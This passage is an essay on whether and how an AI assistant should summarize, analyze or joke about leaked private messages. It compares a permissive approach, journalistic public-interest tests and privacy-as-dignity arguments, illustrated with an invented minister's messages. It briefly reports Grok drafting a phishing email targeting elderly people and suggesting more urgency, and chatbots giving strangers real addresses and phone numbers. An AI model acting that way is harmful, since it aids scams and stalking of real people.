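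The minister's message about the contract would probably pass that test, and the one about the brother's marriage would almost certainly fail it. Archives are harder to judge because they contain both kinds of message. In 2019, two federal judges considered the stolen DNC emails. Judge Koeltl found that they let voters "look behind the curtain" of a major party during an election. A judge in Virginia put off the question, noting the volume of private and arguably embarrassing personal information in the emails.

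Supporters of the permissive view can point out that these cases are about disclosure to the public. Breyer noted that the wiretap laws did not forbid anyone to receive the tape, and a user who reads a summary of the marriage message has not disclosed anything. Also, if judges with lawyers on both sides cannot agree on what an archive is about, an assistant is unlikely to sort it reliably in seconds. This is a fair answer to the charge of illegality, but it does not show that summarizing gossip is worth doing. The arguments from equal access and company power do not show it either, because both are about politics, and people do not need a newsroom's help to debate the brother's marriage.

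### Stalkers, blackmailers and abusive partners

Some people who paste in private messages mean harm. A stalker could give an assistant a celebrity's leaked emails and ask where she spends her weekends. An archive with travel details, like the Kash Patel leak, would make that easier to answer. A blackmailer could ask which of a minister's messages would be most damaging. An abusive husband could paste in texts from the phone of his wife, a member of parliament, and ask for proof that she is unstable.

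The user may also be the hacker, or an insider who promised to keep the messages secret, and *Bartnicki* protects neither. A federal appeals court held that Congressman James McDermott had no First Amendment right to give reporters a tape of an illegally recorded call, because he had a duty of confidentiality as a member of the House ethics committee. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in *Bartnicki*, warned that an eavesdropper could "launder the interception through a third party". An assistant that doesn't ask where messages came from could make this easier.

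Supporters usually reply that the assistant can judge a request by its purpose. American courts have similarly protected people who asked for documents after someone else had stolen them, but have been much less willing to protect people who joined in the theft. An assistant could summarize a celebrity's emails about a film contract but refuse to work out her weekly movements from the same archive. It could describe a minister's messages but refuse to draft a threat. This approach treats most users as ordinary readers, which they probably are.

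OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. Asking the user for a reason would not help much, because a blackmailer can claim to be a reporter. It would also fit poorly with OpenAI's approach to other requests. Under the Model Spec, for example, a model should not stress the need for an ethical justification when a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan. So the assistant has to rely mostly on what the request itself reveals.

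Assistants can fail to act on even an openly stated bad purpose. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters asked Grok for a phishing email aimed at elderly people. Grok wrote one and, without prompting, suggested making it more urgent. Better training could fix that failure, but it cannot help an assistant detect a bad purpose when the request contains no sign of one.

The reply works best against the stalker, whose question about weekends reveals the purpose. The assistant should be stricter still when it can search the web, because RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that chatbots have given strangers people's real phone numbers and home addresses. Blackmail is a serious problem when only the blackmailer has the messages, and a smaller one when they are already public, because nobody pays to hide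 what everyone can read. The assistant cannot always tell whether messages are public. The reply is weakest against the abusive husband, whose question, "What do these texts show about her state of mind?", is word for word what a curious stranger might ask about a politician in the news.

A defender of this approach can accept that the assistant will help some malicious users and argue that refusing everyone would deny useful help to far more people. This argument is persuasive if a summary gives a malicious user little more than they would get from reading the messages. It is less persuasive for psychological analysis, which can give an abuser a new accusation that sounds authoritative.

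### The minister's messages on the permissive view

An assistant following this view would summarize all four messages. If the user wanted jokes, it would write them about any of the messages, including the aide and the marriage, since mocking public figures is ordinary and the view has no separate rule for third parties. If the user asked what is wrong with the minister, it would interpret all four messages, and could discuss the apparent favoritism in the first, the contempt in the second, the strain in the third and the indiscretion in the fourth. It could still say that the messages are too little evidence for a diagnosis, because agreeing to analyze a text does not mean inventing facts about its writer. It would refuse only if the request showed a harmful purpose, such as using the brother's marriage to put pressure on the minister or finding out where the aide lives.

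## The case for an editor's public-interest test

A newspaper editor who received the minister's four messages would probably print the one about the contract and leave out the one about the brother's marriage. Supporters of a public-interest test want an AI assistant to make the same distinction. Editors and judges have long decided how much of a person's private correspondence the public should read, and they have published their methods. An assistant that used these methods could help with a leak by judging each message separately.

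### What counts as the public interest

British newspapers and magazines that sign a contract with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) agree to follow its Editors' Code. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* is the version in force since January 2025. Under it, everyone has a right to respect for their private life, health and correspondence, "including digital communications", and editors must justify any intrusion without consent. They can do so by showing a public interest, which includes:

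- exposing crime or serious impropriety
- protecting public health or safety
- preventing a person or organization from misleading the public
- revealing that someone has failed to meet an obligation
- revealing a miscarriage of justice
- contributing to public debate, including debate about unethical or incompetent conduct that concerns the public
- revealing that someone has concealed any of these things

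The BBC gives a similar list in Section 1 of its *Editorial Guidelines* and acknowledges that "there is no single definition of public interest". The list goes beyond exposing misconduct and includes information that helps people understand or decide on matters of public importance. Macron's text to Trump about Greenland would qualify because readers learned something about French policy from it, even though it revealed no wrongdoing.

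Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), a looser guide for American journalists, they should balance the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort. The code also gives private people a stronger claim to decide what others learn about them than it gives public figures or anyone else who pursues power or attention. It may soon change. A committee plans to present revisions to the society's board by the end of 2026, according to Deggans in *Why I joined the effort to update the SPJ Ethics Code*.

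Public curiosity is not enough under any of these rules. The Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid pandering to "lurid curiosity", even if others do. The UK Supreme Court (2016) likewise upheld a temporary ban on a tabloid publisher's story about a person's sexual encounters, finding no public interest "in a legal sense, however absorbing it might be" to readers. People tend to be most curious about the most intimate messages, so a test that counted curiosity would give the least protection against the worst intrusions.

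The category of public debate is harder to keep narrow, because a newspaper can start a debate by printing a story and then cite that debate as its justification. Editors therefore need further limits.

### Proportion, method and third parties

Under the Editors' Code, an editor who relies on the public interest must have reasonably believed that publication would serve it and be proportionate to it. The editor must also be able to explain how they reached that decision at the time. Because publication must be proportionate, a good reason to print one email does not by itself justify printing the whole inbox.

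Editors also have to consider how a source got the material. IPSO's rules forbid newspapers to publish intercepted messages, or digital information taken without consent, unless the public interest justifies it. So an editor starts with a presumption against using a hacked archive and needs a public-interest reason to overcome it. Editors still need that reason after *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, which protected the broadcast of an illegally recorded call, because the Society of Professional Journalists distinguishes legal access to information from an ethical justification for publishing it.

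*Section 7*, the BBC's guidelines on privacy, likewise states that a story's publication by other media may not justify the BBC in reporting it. It also bans "fishing expeditions", in which a program secretly records people in the hope of catching wrongdoing, without initial evidence of it. The ban concerns recording, but the same reasoning counts against asking an assistant to search ten years of somebody's email for anything embarrassing.

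It can be very hard to establish how someone obtained a piece of information. In July 2026, after a 46-day trial, Mr Justice Nicklin dismissed the claims of seven people who accused the publisher of the Daily Mail of gathering information about them unlawfully. According to Inforrm's *Lawrence and others v Associated Newspapers* (2026), the judge would not infer unlawful methods where a lawful source remained a realistic possibility. An assistant that sees only pasted text is in a much worse position to judge. It should not guess how the messages were obtained, but it can take the method into account when the user mentions it or the leak is well known.

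The privacy clause of the Editors' Code covers "everyone", so an editor who can justify exposing a minister needs a separate justification for exposing third parties, such as the minister's brother. The code also says explicitly that newspapers should not generally identify the relatives or friends of people accused of crime without their consent, unless they are genuinely relevant to the story. Editors may not use a parent's fame as the only justification for publishing details of a child's private life, and they need an exceptional public interest to override the interests of a child under 16.

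### From the Sony emails to the Vance dossier

In November 2014, hackers released a huge archive from Sony Pictures. The FBI blamed North Korea, which had objected to *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about assassinating the country's leader. The archive contained executives' emails as well as employees' medical information and Social Security numbers.

Reporters found that the female stars of *American Hustle* had received a smaller share of its profits than their male co-stars. They also reported that the studio's co-chair, Amy Pascal, and the producer Scott Rudin had exchanged racially insensitive jokes about which films President Obama would like. The pay story easily passes a public-interest test because it added evidence to an existing debate about unequal pay. The jokes are a closer case because neither Pascal nor Rudin held public office, though Pascal had considerable power over which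 films Americans saw. Many outlets also printed Rudin's insults about a film star, which had little value beyond entertainment. The screenwriter Aaron Sorkin, whose own emails were in the archive, accused the press of helping the hackers.

The Democratic emails of 2016 raised the same problem during an election. Some deserved coverage, such as those in which Donna Brazile allegedly passed debate questions to the Clinton campaign, but newspapers also reported on emails that did not, including John Podesta's advice on cooking risotto. WikiLeaks released Podesta's emails in batches over the last month of the campaign, giving reporters new material almost daily. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was behind the hacking and wanted to damage Clinton. In December 2016 The New York Times wrote that it and every other major publication had in effect become an instrument of Russian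 intelligence. Zelinsky makes much the same point in describing the press as a conduit.

Editors could have applied the test carefully to every email and still helped the hackers, because the hackers chose whose emails the public would see and WikiLeaks chose when. An editor who assesses messages one at a time can't correct for the other side's missing messages, but can tell readers who released the emails and why, and can refuse to lead the news with every new batch.

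Editors were more cautious in 2024. That summer, someone using the name Robert sent Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post a 271-page file that Donald Trump's campaign had compiled to assess J.D. Vance's weaknesses as a vice-presidential candidate. American officials attributed the theft to Iran. All three outlets reported the hack but withheld the file. The Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, explained that the material was not fresh or newsworthy enough. Politico considered the documents' origin more newsworthy than their contents.

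Critics saw a double standard, since the same outlets had relied heavily on the Democratic emails. But the Vance file drew largely on his public record, whereas the emails showed what party officials had told one another in private. Editors could have applied the same test in 2016 and 2024 and reached different decisions, although regret about 2016 probably made them stricter.

Withholding the file did not keep it from the public. The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published it in September 2024, arguing that voters should be able to read it. His copy included Vance's home addresses, which voters did not need. An editor who thought the file deserved publication could have removed the addresses and published the rest.

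The coverage of Kash Patel's hacked email shows that a useful report may need little private detail. Bloomberg listed the kinds of documents exposed, so readers could judge how serious the breach was without seeing an account number.

Assistants can easily adopt the practice of naming the leaker. If a user pastes emails from a well-known hack, the assistant can say in one sentence who released them and what that group apparently wanted. The user loses nothing and can better judge why these emails became public and others did not.

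### What judges weigh

European judges have developed their own version of the test because they have to reconcile two rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, neither of which automatically overrides the other. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression.

In *Axel Springer v. Germany* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights set out six criteria:

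1. what the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
2. how well known the person is, and what the report is about
3. how the person has behaved in the past, including toward the media
4. how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true
5. the content, form and consequences of the publication
6. how severe a penalty the publisher faces

The case concerned an actor who played a police superintendent in a popular German television series. Police arrested him with a small amount of cocaine at the Munich beer festival, and the tabloid Bild reported the arrest and later his conviction. German courts banned the articles. The European Court accepted that the offense was not very serious and that newspapers would probably have ignored it if he had been unknown. But it found that the ban violated Article 10, because the actor was well known for playing a law enforcer,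 the arrest had taken place in public, he had discussed his private life in interviews, and a prosecutor had confirmed the facts.

The judges also cited earlier rulings that a president's rumored marital difficulties and a famous singer's money troubles were not matters of general interest. The marriage of a minister's friend's brother would qualify even less. The judges added that people do not lose all protection by giving interviews. A minister who had once talked to a magazine about stress would therefore have a weaker claim to privacy about sleeplessness, but would still have one.

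These criteria set out what judges should consider but not how to weigh it, so courts can disagree when applying them to the same facts. One German court held that the actor was not at the center of public attention, while another considered him well known and very popular. An assistant would face the same difficulty with someone like Paul Ovenden, who rose to a senior post only after he wrote his messages.

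A case about a letter from the Duchess of Sussex to her father, Thomas Markle, was decided on proportion. Friends of the duchess had described the letter to People magazine as an attempt to repair the relationship. It was really a reprimand that asked him to stop talking to the press, and Markle gave it to the Mail on Sunday to correct the record. The newspaper printed 585 of the letter's 1,250 words across five articles, according to the law firm Stewarts in *Meghan Markle victorious as Associated Newspapers loses appeal in privacy case*.

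The Duchess of Sussex won her privacy case against the publisher of the Mail on Sunday, which had printed parts of her letter to her father, Thomas Markle. According to the Court of Appeal's official summary of *Duchess of Sussex v Associated Newspapers* (2021), the judges accepted that the newspaper could have justified using one paragraph to show that People magazine had misdescribed the letter, but not printing half of it. The articles presented the letter as a sensational revelation and gave little space to Thomas Markle's defense.

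A recipient leaked the letter, and its writer was one of the most famous women in the world. The newspaper also had a legitimate point to make, but it lost because it printed far more than that point required. The Court of Appeal endorsed the principle that "privacy rights can survive a degree of publicity", so the public's existing knowledge of the letter did not help the newspaper.

### The PPT case

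In late October 2026 a famous man asked the High Court in London to stop ITN, which makes news programs for ITV, and the Guardian's publisher from reporting allegations about him. The court called him PPT. The allegations were that he had abused his status to contact young women and seek sex with them. He denies being a sexual predator or abusing his power, and says he has broken no law. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

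PPT argued that publication would put him at risk of suicide, not that the allegations were private. He relied on the rights to life and to freedom from degrading treatment, as well as on Article 8. Ponsford (2026), in *Judge rules against 'famous man'*, reports that nobody had previously used the first two rights to seek an injunction against a news story or documentary.

Mr Justice Nicklin accepted that the risk was real but dismissed the claim on 3 November. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) explains that the state had already taken responsibility for PPT's safety through its psychiatric services, so the court had no separate duty to ban the reports. The Article 8 claim failed because Article 8 does not itself let one private party sue another. Nicklin added that even if it did, the case for publication was much stronger. PPT had permission to appeal but did not do so. A week after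 the ruling, the two outlets published their reports and named him.

Two commentators have criticized the reasoning. Wragg (2026), in *Case Law*, compares the ruling with *ZXC v Bloomberg*, in which the UK Supreme Court held that people under police investigation can generally expect privacy until they are charged. The judges wanted to protect the presumption of innocence, because readers tend to assume that a suspect is guilty. Wragg finds it inconsistent to give this protection to people the police suspect but not to people journalists accuse.

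Two points partly answer Wragg's argument. PPT never sued for misuse of private information, so the judge was not deciding the same question as the court in *ZXC*. Newspapers also investigate powerful people partly because the police sometimes fail to, and making newspapers wait for a charge would protect people the police had overlooked. But Wragg is right that publicity can punish someone before anyone has proved anything. An assistant that reads the message about the contract should therefore describe what the minister wrote and why it looks improper, without declaring the minister corrupt.

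Camp (2026), in *Case Law*, accepts the result but objects to how the judge treated the right to life. In Camp's view, the duty to protect life belongs to the whole state, including the courts, so a judge can't leave it to a hospital. The hospital's care should instead affect how much anyone can reasonably ask of the court. This criticism seems sound, and it doesn't affect the decision to publish.

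The ruling settled only what a court would stop. An editor deciding what to print must still consider the consequences, as the European Court's fifth criterion requires. In the third message, the minister wrote of not sleeping for weeks and starting medication. Someone in that state may be vulnerable, which is a reason to avoid dwelling on the message even if the public has some interest in a minister's health.

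### Six questions for an assistant

Regulators and courts first ask whether someone intruded on a person's privacy and only then whether the public interest justified it, according to Oxford University Press' *News-gathering avoiding unjustified intrusion*, a supplement to a textbook for journalists. An assistant could follow the same order:

1. Would the writer reasonably expect the message to stay private?
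2. What would the public learn from it about the use of power, wrongdoing, safety or another matter of public debate?
3. Whose private life does it expose, and is that person a public figure?
4. How much detail does the public need to understand the point?
5. Who released the messages, how and why, and are they genuine?
6. Does the kind of answer that the user wants serve the public point, or does it only add to the intrusion?

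If the answer to the first question is no, the assistant can treat the message like any other text. The minister sent all four messages privately to a friend, so the assistant has to go on to the next question.

On the second question, the message about the contract clearly passes because it suggests that a minister promised public money to a donor's firm before other bidders had a fair chance, which any editor would call serious impropriety. The public learns nothing from the news about the marriage. It learns a little about how the minister treats staff from the insult to the aide, and would learn more if the minister were facing complaints of bullying.

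The minister's health is the hardest of the four. Voters have an interest in whether a minister can do the job, but the message does not show that the minister did it badly, since many people take medication and work well. If the minister had told Parliament there was no health problem, the message would be evidence that the minister had misled the public, and an editor might print it. Without such a statement, most editors would probably leave it out.

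The third question protects the aide, the brother and his wife. The aide's name adds nothing to the point about how the minister treats staff, so the assistant should omit it. The officials who prepared the Mandelson papers similarly removed the names of junior officials.

The fourth question matters most for the contract. Readers need to know that the firm belongs to a donor and that the bidding was still open, because those facts make the promise improper. They may also need the minister's exact words, since a paraphrase could make a vague remark sound like a definite promise. They don't need the rest of the conversation to understand the promise.

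On the fifth question, the assistant cannot confirm that the minister wrote the messages. It can say that they "appear to show" a promise and suggest comparing the date with the official bidding timetable.

A summary that followed this test would begin with the contract and explain why the timing matters. It would briefly mention that the minister was rude about a junior colleague, then say that the other two messages concern the minister's health and another family's private life, without giving details. If the summary left out half the messages without saying so, it would mislead a user who had not read them.

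The sixth question applies to the other two requests. The Editors' Code expressly protects the freedom to be satirical, so the assistant can joke about the minister's idea of a fair competition. But the code also requires newspapers to avoid pejorative references to a person's physical or mental illness and to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact, with no public-interest exception to either rule. An editor following the first rule would cut jokes about the medication. An assistant that stated "The minister is depressed" as a finding would break the second, because the claim is conjecture.

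The test gives different results for different public figures. If the four messages came from a singer, there would be no public contract to discuss and less reason to mention the singer's health. An executive who promised a supply contract to a friend might be cheating shareholders, which would matter to the public if the company were large. Someone briefly in the news for witnessing an accident would keep almost all their privacy, since only messages about the accident would have any public value.

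### An answer to one person

The main objection is that an assistant is not a newspaper. The Mail on Sunday showed the duchess's letter to its readers, most of whom would otherwise never have seen it, whereas the user already has the minister's messages. If nobody else learns anything, an editor's test seems not to apply, because nothing is published.

American law offers some support for this objection. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) discusses a 2025 Florida ruling in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. If that right is what matters, the comparison with a reader is better than the one with a publisher, and nobody applies a public-interest test to what people read at home.

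The comparison with a reader is incomplete, however, because a popular assistant may receive the same leaked archive from thousands of users, most of whom will ask roughly the same question. If it mentions the brother's marriage prominently each time, thousands of people who would have skimmed past that message will remember it. What the assistant regularly chooses to mention can influence what the public takes from a leak, much as a newspaper's choices do, even though no single answer is a publication. Some users will also post what they receive.

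An assistant also lacks the facts an editor has. According to Ponsford, the journalists investigating PPT reportedly spoke to more than 100 people over several years, including more than 30 who said they had first-hand knowledge. Before publishing, they sent him letters with 278 numbered points and asked for his response. An assistant can't call the minister to ask whether the contract went ahead, or find the aide and ask about bullying. Even with web search, it can check claims only against what others have already published.

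Many of the hard cases depend on missing facts, such as whether the minister lied to Parliament about being ill. This is a serious problem for any assistant that uses the test to decide whether to answer at all. If it refused whenever it could not establish a public interest, it would often refuse to discuss real misconduct, particularly early in a scandal, when little else is public. The missing facts are also a good reason for it to be cautious about what it says the messages prove.

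Accountability is harder for an assistant to reproduce. A newspaper that breaks the Editors' Code must correct significant errors promptly and prominently, and publish any ruling against it in full. The minister can complain about an article because it is public, but will probably never see what an assistant told a stranger. An unfair answer is therefore unlikely to lead to a complaint or a correction.

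Traditional editors have also lost some of the authority that a company would borrow from them. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes Liz Kelly Nelson, founder of an organization that supports independent journalists, as unsure how relevant the American code still is, because audiences have turned away from institutional media. When Klippenstein published the Vance file, he showed that one writer can release what three large newsrooms withheld. But this weakens the claim that editors can keep material from the public more than it weakens their reasons for judging that some material matters and some does not.

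The test would also give the company that makes the assistant power over political debate, which is one of the main arguments for analyzing everything. Its six questions leave plenty of room for bias. If a model treated one party's gossip as newsworthy and the other party's as private, each answer might look reasonable on its own. This is a realistic worry because the Oversight Board found that models refused to criticize some leaders more often than others.

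The best reply to these objections is to use the test mainly to decide how much attention each message gets, and only rarely to decide whether to answer. The Court of Appeal objected to how much of the duchess's letter the Mail on Sunday had printed for the purpose it claimed, but did not say the newspaper could never mention the letter. An assistant can likewise give the contract a full paragraph, the aide a clause and the marriage no detail, while leaving the user free to ask about any of them.

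In *Professor Arday Tragedy*, Wragg (2026) responds to the press's treatment of a professor by suggesting a new clause for the Editors' Code: "Journalists must not fixate on specific individuals without good reason." He thinks constant attention can itself put unbearable pressure on someone. The minister will not feel any pressure from one user's private conversation with an assistant, but the distinction between mentioning something and dwelling on it is still useful to the assistant, because users often ask for one more joke or theory long after the public point is clear.

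Using the test this way answers most of the objections. An assistant can decide to give a contract more space than a marriage with fewer facts than it would need to rule the marriage off limits. A mistake also does the user less harm, since they can correct it with one more question. The company still has some influence over what users notice first, but it would have that without a test, because any summary involves selection.

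If the user then asks, "What does the last message say?", the assistant can answer in one sentence that the friend's brother is leaving his wife. Refusing would protect nobody, because the user can scroll up and read the message. If the user asks why the marriage failed, the assistant should decline to speculate, because the message does not give a reason and knowing it would not serve the public interest.

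The test should be stricter when the user wants something to publish. Someone who asks for a blog post or a thread about the minister's messages is asking for help publishing them, so the objection that the assistant isn't publishing anything largely fails. Like an editor, the assistant should write about the contract, leave out the aide's name and the brother's marriage, and tell the user why. It should also leave out the minister's health, unless the user can point to a public statement that the message contradicts.

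## The case for declining out of respect for the people in the messages

Supporters of a third view focus on the people who wrote the messages or appear in them, rather than on the public benefit an editor would consider. They argue that going through someone's private correspondence without permission wrongs that person even if no harm follows, and that an assistant should usually decline to take part.

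### Privacy as dignity

The best-known form of this argument comes from *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis. They were responding to newspapers that had turned gossip into a trade and to cameras that could take a portrait without the sitter's knowledge. They looked for the principle behind older rulings against publishing private letters. Judges had often treated a letter as the writer's property, but they protected worthless letters as firmly as valuable ones. Warren and Brandeis imagined a man who tells his son in a letter that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. The law forbids others to publish this in order to protect the fact about his marriage rather than his prose. They concluded that the rulings protected an "inviolate personality", which includes the right to decide how far one's thoughts and feelings reach other people.

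On this account, summarizing a private letter can be as wrong as copying it. Warren and Brandeis cite *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), in which an English court prohibited people from publishing even a short description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. They also thought that a stranger who gets hold of a letter must respect the writer's right, just as its recipient must. A publisher cannot defend himself by saying that the facts are true or that he bears the writer no ill will, because the right is to stop others from depicting one's private life at all.

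However, they were writing about publication. They expected the law to give no remedy in most cases where people only talk about someone's private affairs, because the injury is usually trifling. An assistant's answer to one curious user is more like a private conversation than a newspaper column, so their argument applies most clearly when the user plans to post the result.

Edward Bloustein's *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity* (1964) defended the idea against William Prosser, a leading authority on American injury law. Prosser thought that people who sued over intrusion were really complaining of mental distress, and he was puzzled that courts compensated some who had suffered no serious distress. According to an essay on Jewish law, *Internet, Privacy, and Progressive Halakhah*, this did not puzzle Bloustein because he thought the wrong was the affront to a person's dignity. Someone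 who secretly watches a neighbor undress wrongs the neighbor, even if the neighbor never finds out.

The minister will probably never learn that a stranger asked an assistant about the medication, but if Bloustein is right, the stranger can wrong the minister anyway. The fact that the message is already out doesn't settle whether discussing it is wrong. In *A Subject of Distaste; An Object of Judgment*, Haldane (2004) describes how the media expose public figures' illnesses and other private troubles or, when the facts are already public, draw wider attention to them and comment on them. An assistant that discusses the minister's insomnia does the latter.

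But Bloustein's argument does not show how much an affront matters when nobody loses anything by it. A fairly modest public benefit might outweigh such an affront.

### Control, reticence and fragments

James Rachels gave a more practical reason in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975). People have different relationships partly because they tell different things to different people. Malloggi (2017) quotes his definition of privacy, which includes the ability to maintain "different sorts of social relationships with different people". The minister told a friend about the sleepless nights and perhaps said nothing to the cabinet. Confiding was part of what made them friends, and the minister could not have confided if every voter had been listening.

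Marvin Briscoe's lawsuit against Reader's Digest shows what can happen when someone loses this control. Briscoe had taken part in a hijacking, served his sentence and kept the crime from his daughter and his friends. More than a decade later, the magazine named him in an article. He said his daughter and friends learned of the crime from the article and abandoned him.

Rachels's argument is a strong objection to the friend leaking the minister's messages, but a weaker one to an assistant analyzing them, because the minister has already lost control over who knows what by the time a user pastes the messages in. The argument applies more strongly to the brother's marriage if his wife has not heard the news, because it matters a great deal to both of them who tells her.

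Thomas Nagel's *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) defends reticence, the custom of leaving much unsaid even when everyone knows it. In *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, a review of Nagel's book of that name, Gardner describes this as a form of civility in which people leave one another's private attitudes alone. Nagel thought Americans had largely given up reticence. He believed the sexual revolution had made them more tolerant but had eventually brought back "the public pillory" for anyone whose sex life interested the public.

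Reticence suits the assistant's position because it applies even to things that both sides already know. A dinner guest who overhears the hosts quarreling does not bring it up, although everyone heard it. So Nagel's argument still applies when the user can already read the message about the medication. But if one of the hosts asked about the quarrel, the guest would probably not refuse to discuss it. Reticence therefore gives an assistant a good reason not to volunteer remarks about the minister's health, but a weaker reason to refuse a direct question.

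In *The Unwanted Gaze* (2000), the law professor and journalist Jeffrey Rosen argues that people who lose their privacy are also wronged when strangers judge them out of context, on fragments the strangers mistake for real knowledge. One of his examples is Monica Lewinsky. Prosecutors investigating President Clinton recovered drafts of unsent letters from her computer. Elliott makes a similar point about chats. People write them in grief, in lust, drunk or under pressure, and the words take on other meanings once they are online without that context.

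More context would make the judgment fairer, but that context is usually more private messages. Judging one joke in the Trigger Me Timbers group fairly would require reading a good deal of other people's conversation.

Rosen's argument leaves room for a single message to be informative. *Slate privacy roundtable (#2)* (McCullagh, 2000) reproduces Eugene Volokh's reply to Rosen that Rosen's description could make much intrusive investigation seem useless, though Volokh allowed that Rosen's book was more cautious. The minister might be able to explain the message about the contract, but few explanations would make it innocent. One sentence about sleep supports almost no judgment of the minister as a person, and an assistant that inferred an illness from it would be intruding further.

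### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more exact method, which she calls contextual integrity and sets out most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She does not sort information into public and private. She asks whether it moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient tells a doctor about depression, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes any such flow of information by five features:

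- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information, such as medical or financial
- the terms of sharing, such as in confidence, for payment or because the law requires it

To apply the method, one identifies the setting and its usual norms, then uses the same five features to describe how the new flow of information differs. A departure from the norms counts as a breach unless someone can justify it. Finally, one asks whether the new flow serves the people affected and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Researchers have also built tests for language models on these features.

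In the invented case, the minister sent all four messages to the friend in confidence. The leak broke that confidence and let anyone read them. When a user pastes the messages into an assistant, the company that runs it also receives them. The messages differ in whom they are about, what type of information they contain, and where that information would normally go.

| Message | Subject | Type of information | Where it would normally go |
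|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | The minister and the donor's firm | Use of public money | Bidders and the public, through official channels |
| The "useless" aide | The aide | Opinion of someone's work | The aide or the aide's managers |
| Sleep and medication | The minister | Health | A doctor, family and chosen friends |
| The marriage | The brother and his wife | Family life | The wife, then anyone the couple choose to tell |

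The message about the marriage is the clearest breach. The brother and his wife neither wrote nor received it, and neither holds any office. Strangers have no reason to learn about the separation, let alone before the wife does. Spreading the news serves no purpose of family life, friendship or government. The breach is worse because the minister's friend exposed their own brother by leaking the message.

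The case against analyzing the message about the contract is the weakest, because the minister broke the norms first. In a fair competition the bids decide the winner, and nobody knows the result before bidding closes. The minister apparently settled the result early and told a friend. The friend broke a confidence by leaking this, but rival bidders and taxpayers had a strong claim to know it.

The other two messages fall in between. People often complain to friends about colleagues, and the aide could reasonably expect such a complaint to go no further. Health information normally stays with the people the patient tells. The prime minister might have a claim to know that a minister was unfit to work, but that would not justify telling the whole country.

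Nissenbaum's method has a weakness when the norms themselves are bad. Members of Trigger Me Timbers expected one another to keep quiet, so at first sight the person who leaked their racist and sexist remarks broke the rules. The last step of the method avoids this result, because silence among politicians about how they regard their constituents does not serve representative government. But that step requires much the same weighing as an editor's public-interest test. The main difference is that Nissenbaum presumes in favor of existing norms and checks separately what each person in the message could expect.

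Checking each flow separately also avoids the absurd result of denying people help with messages sent to them. People often ask assistants what a message from a boss or a sister means, and they rarely have the writer's permission. Elliott describes a woman she calls Agnes, whose husband texted her false claims that she had not fed their children. If Agnes had asked an assistant how to respond, a rule against analyzing messages without the writer's consent would have protected her husband and left her without help. Contextual integrity would allow her request, because people who receive a troubling message ordinarily seek advice about it.

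### Does analysis make the assistant complicit?

Supporters of declining can argue that an assistant that analyzes the messages would be complicit in the leak, even though the leaker did more to wrong the people in them than the assistant could. The leaker wanted people to read the messages and talk about them, and an assistant that sorts and explains them helps the leaker succeed. On this view, the assistant should not help complete a wrong that someone else began.

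The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Privacy of the Self in a Culture of Exposure* (2019) similarly blames the audience as well as journalists for intrusive journalism. Warren and Brandeis had a legal version of this idea. They discuss a case in which a court barred a man from using recipes for veterinary medicines that he had secretly copied from his employer. The judge relied on the man's breach of trust, but Warren and Brandeis saw no sound reason to treat a stranger who had sneaked a look at the recipes any differently.

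However, "never use the fruits of a wrong" is false as a general rule. A surgeon may transplant a murder victim's kidney without taking part in the murder. If a burglar finds photographs of child abuse and hands them to the police, the police should use them. Surgeons disagree about using an anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf, a Nazi professor in Vienna, whose artists drew partly from the bodies of executed prisoners. Some will not open it, while others use it for its exceptional detail and think patients should know where it came from.

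A leak differs from these cases because each new reader repeats part of the original wrong, which was reading private messages without permission, whereas the transplant does not kill the victim again. This is clearest with a stolen intimate video, since anyone who chooses to watch it wrongs the person in it, even if someone else stole it. The same reasoning applies less strongly to the messages about the minister's medication and the brother's marriage. It does not apply to the message about the contract, because the minister had no right to keep such a promise secret from taxpayers, so they wrong nobody by reading it. An assistant that explains that message is in much the same position as the police with the burglar's photographs.

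Using stolen messages can also encourage more theft, because hackers who can count on attention have a reason to hack again. This concern is strongest when a foreign government picks the victim and the timing, as with John Podesta's emails, and weaker when a friend leaks a few messages, perhaps on impulse. But because hackers get most of their attention from the press and social media, a refusal by one company's assistant would probably deter few of them.

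Complicity is also a matter of degree. An assistant helps with the leak itself when someone uploads a freshly stolen archive and asks it to find the embarrassing parts, but not when someone asks a year later why Andrew Gwynne lost his job.

The complicity argument does not apply to compelled disclosure, because nothing was leaked. Warren and Brandeis expressly exempted anything published in a court or a legislature. An assistant could therefore discuss the texts between Sam Altman and Mira Murati from the OpenAI trial, or the official Mandelson papers, without contributing to anyone's wrongdoing. When a user's text mixes official papers with leaked ones, the assistant has no way to recognize the leak, so it can hardly be complicit in it.

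Declining also cannot make the minister's conversation private again. The New Republic's *Take the Fourth* argues that a judge should have stopped lawyers from questioning Clinton about Lewinsky, because nobody can restore privacy once such questions have been asked and answered. Supporters of declining have to believe that staying out of the conversation is worthwhile anyway.

### How much privacy do officials keep?

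Many philosophers think the minister has less to complain about than a private person would. Dennis Thompson, a leading writer on ethics in public office, accepts that officials' private lives deserve some protection, but he thinks officials "should not expect to enjoy the same protection as ordinary citizens do" because citizens have to hold them accountable. Devine, in *The Political Privacy Dilemma* (2023), treats this as the orthodox position. The British public seems to have shared it, at least in 2006, when only 26% of people surveyed thought MPs and ministers should have the right to keep their private lives private.

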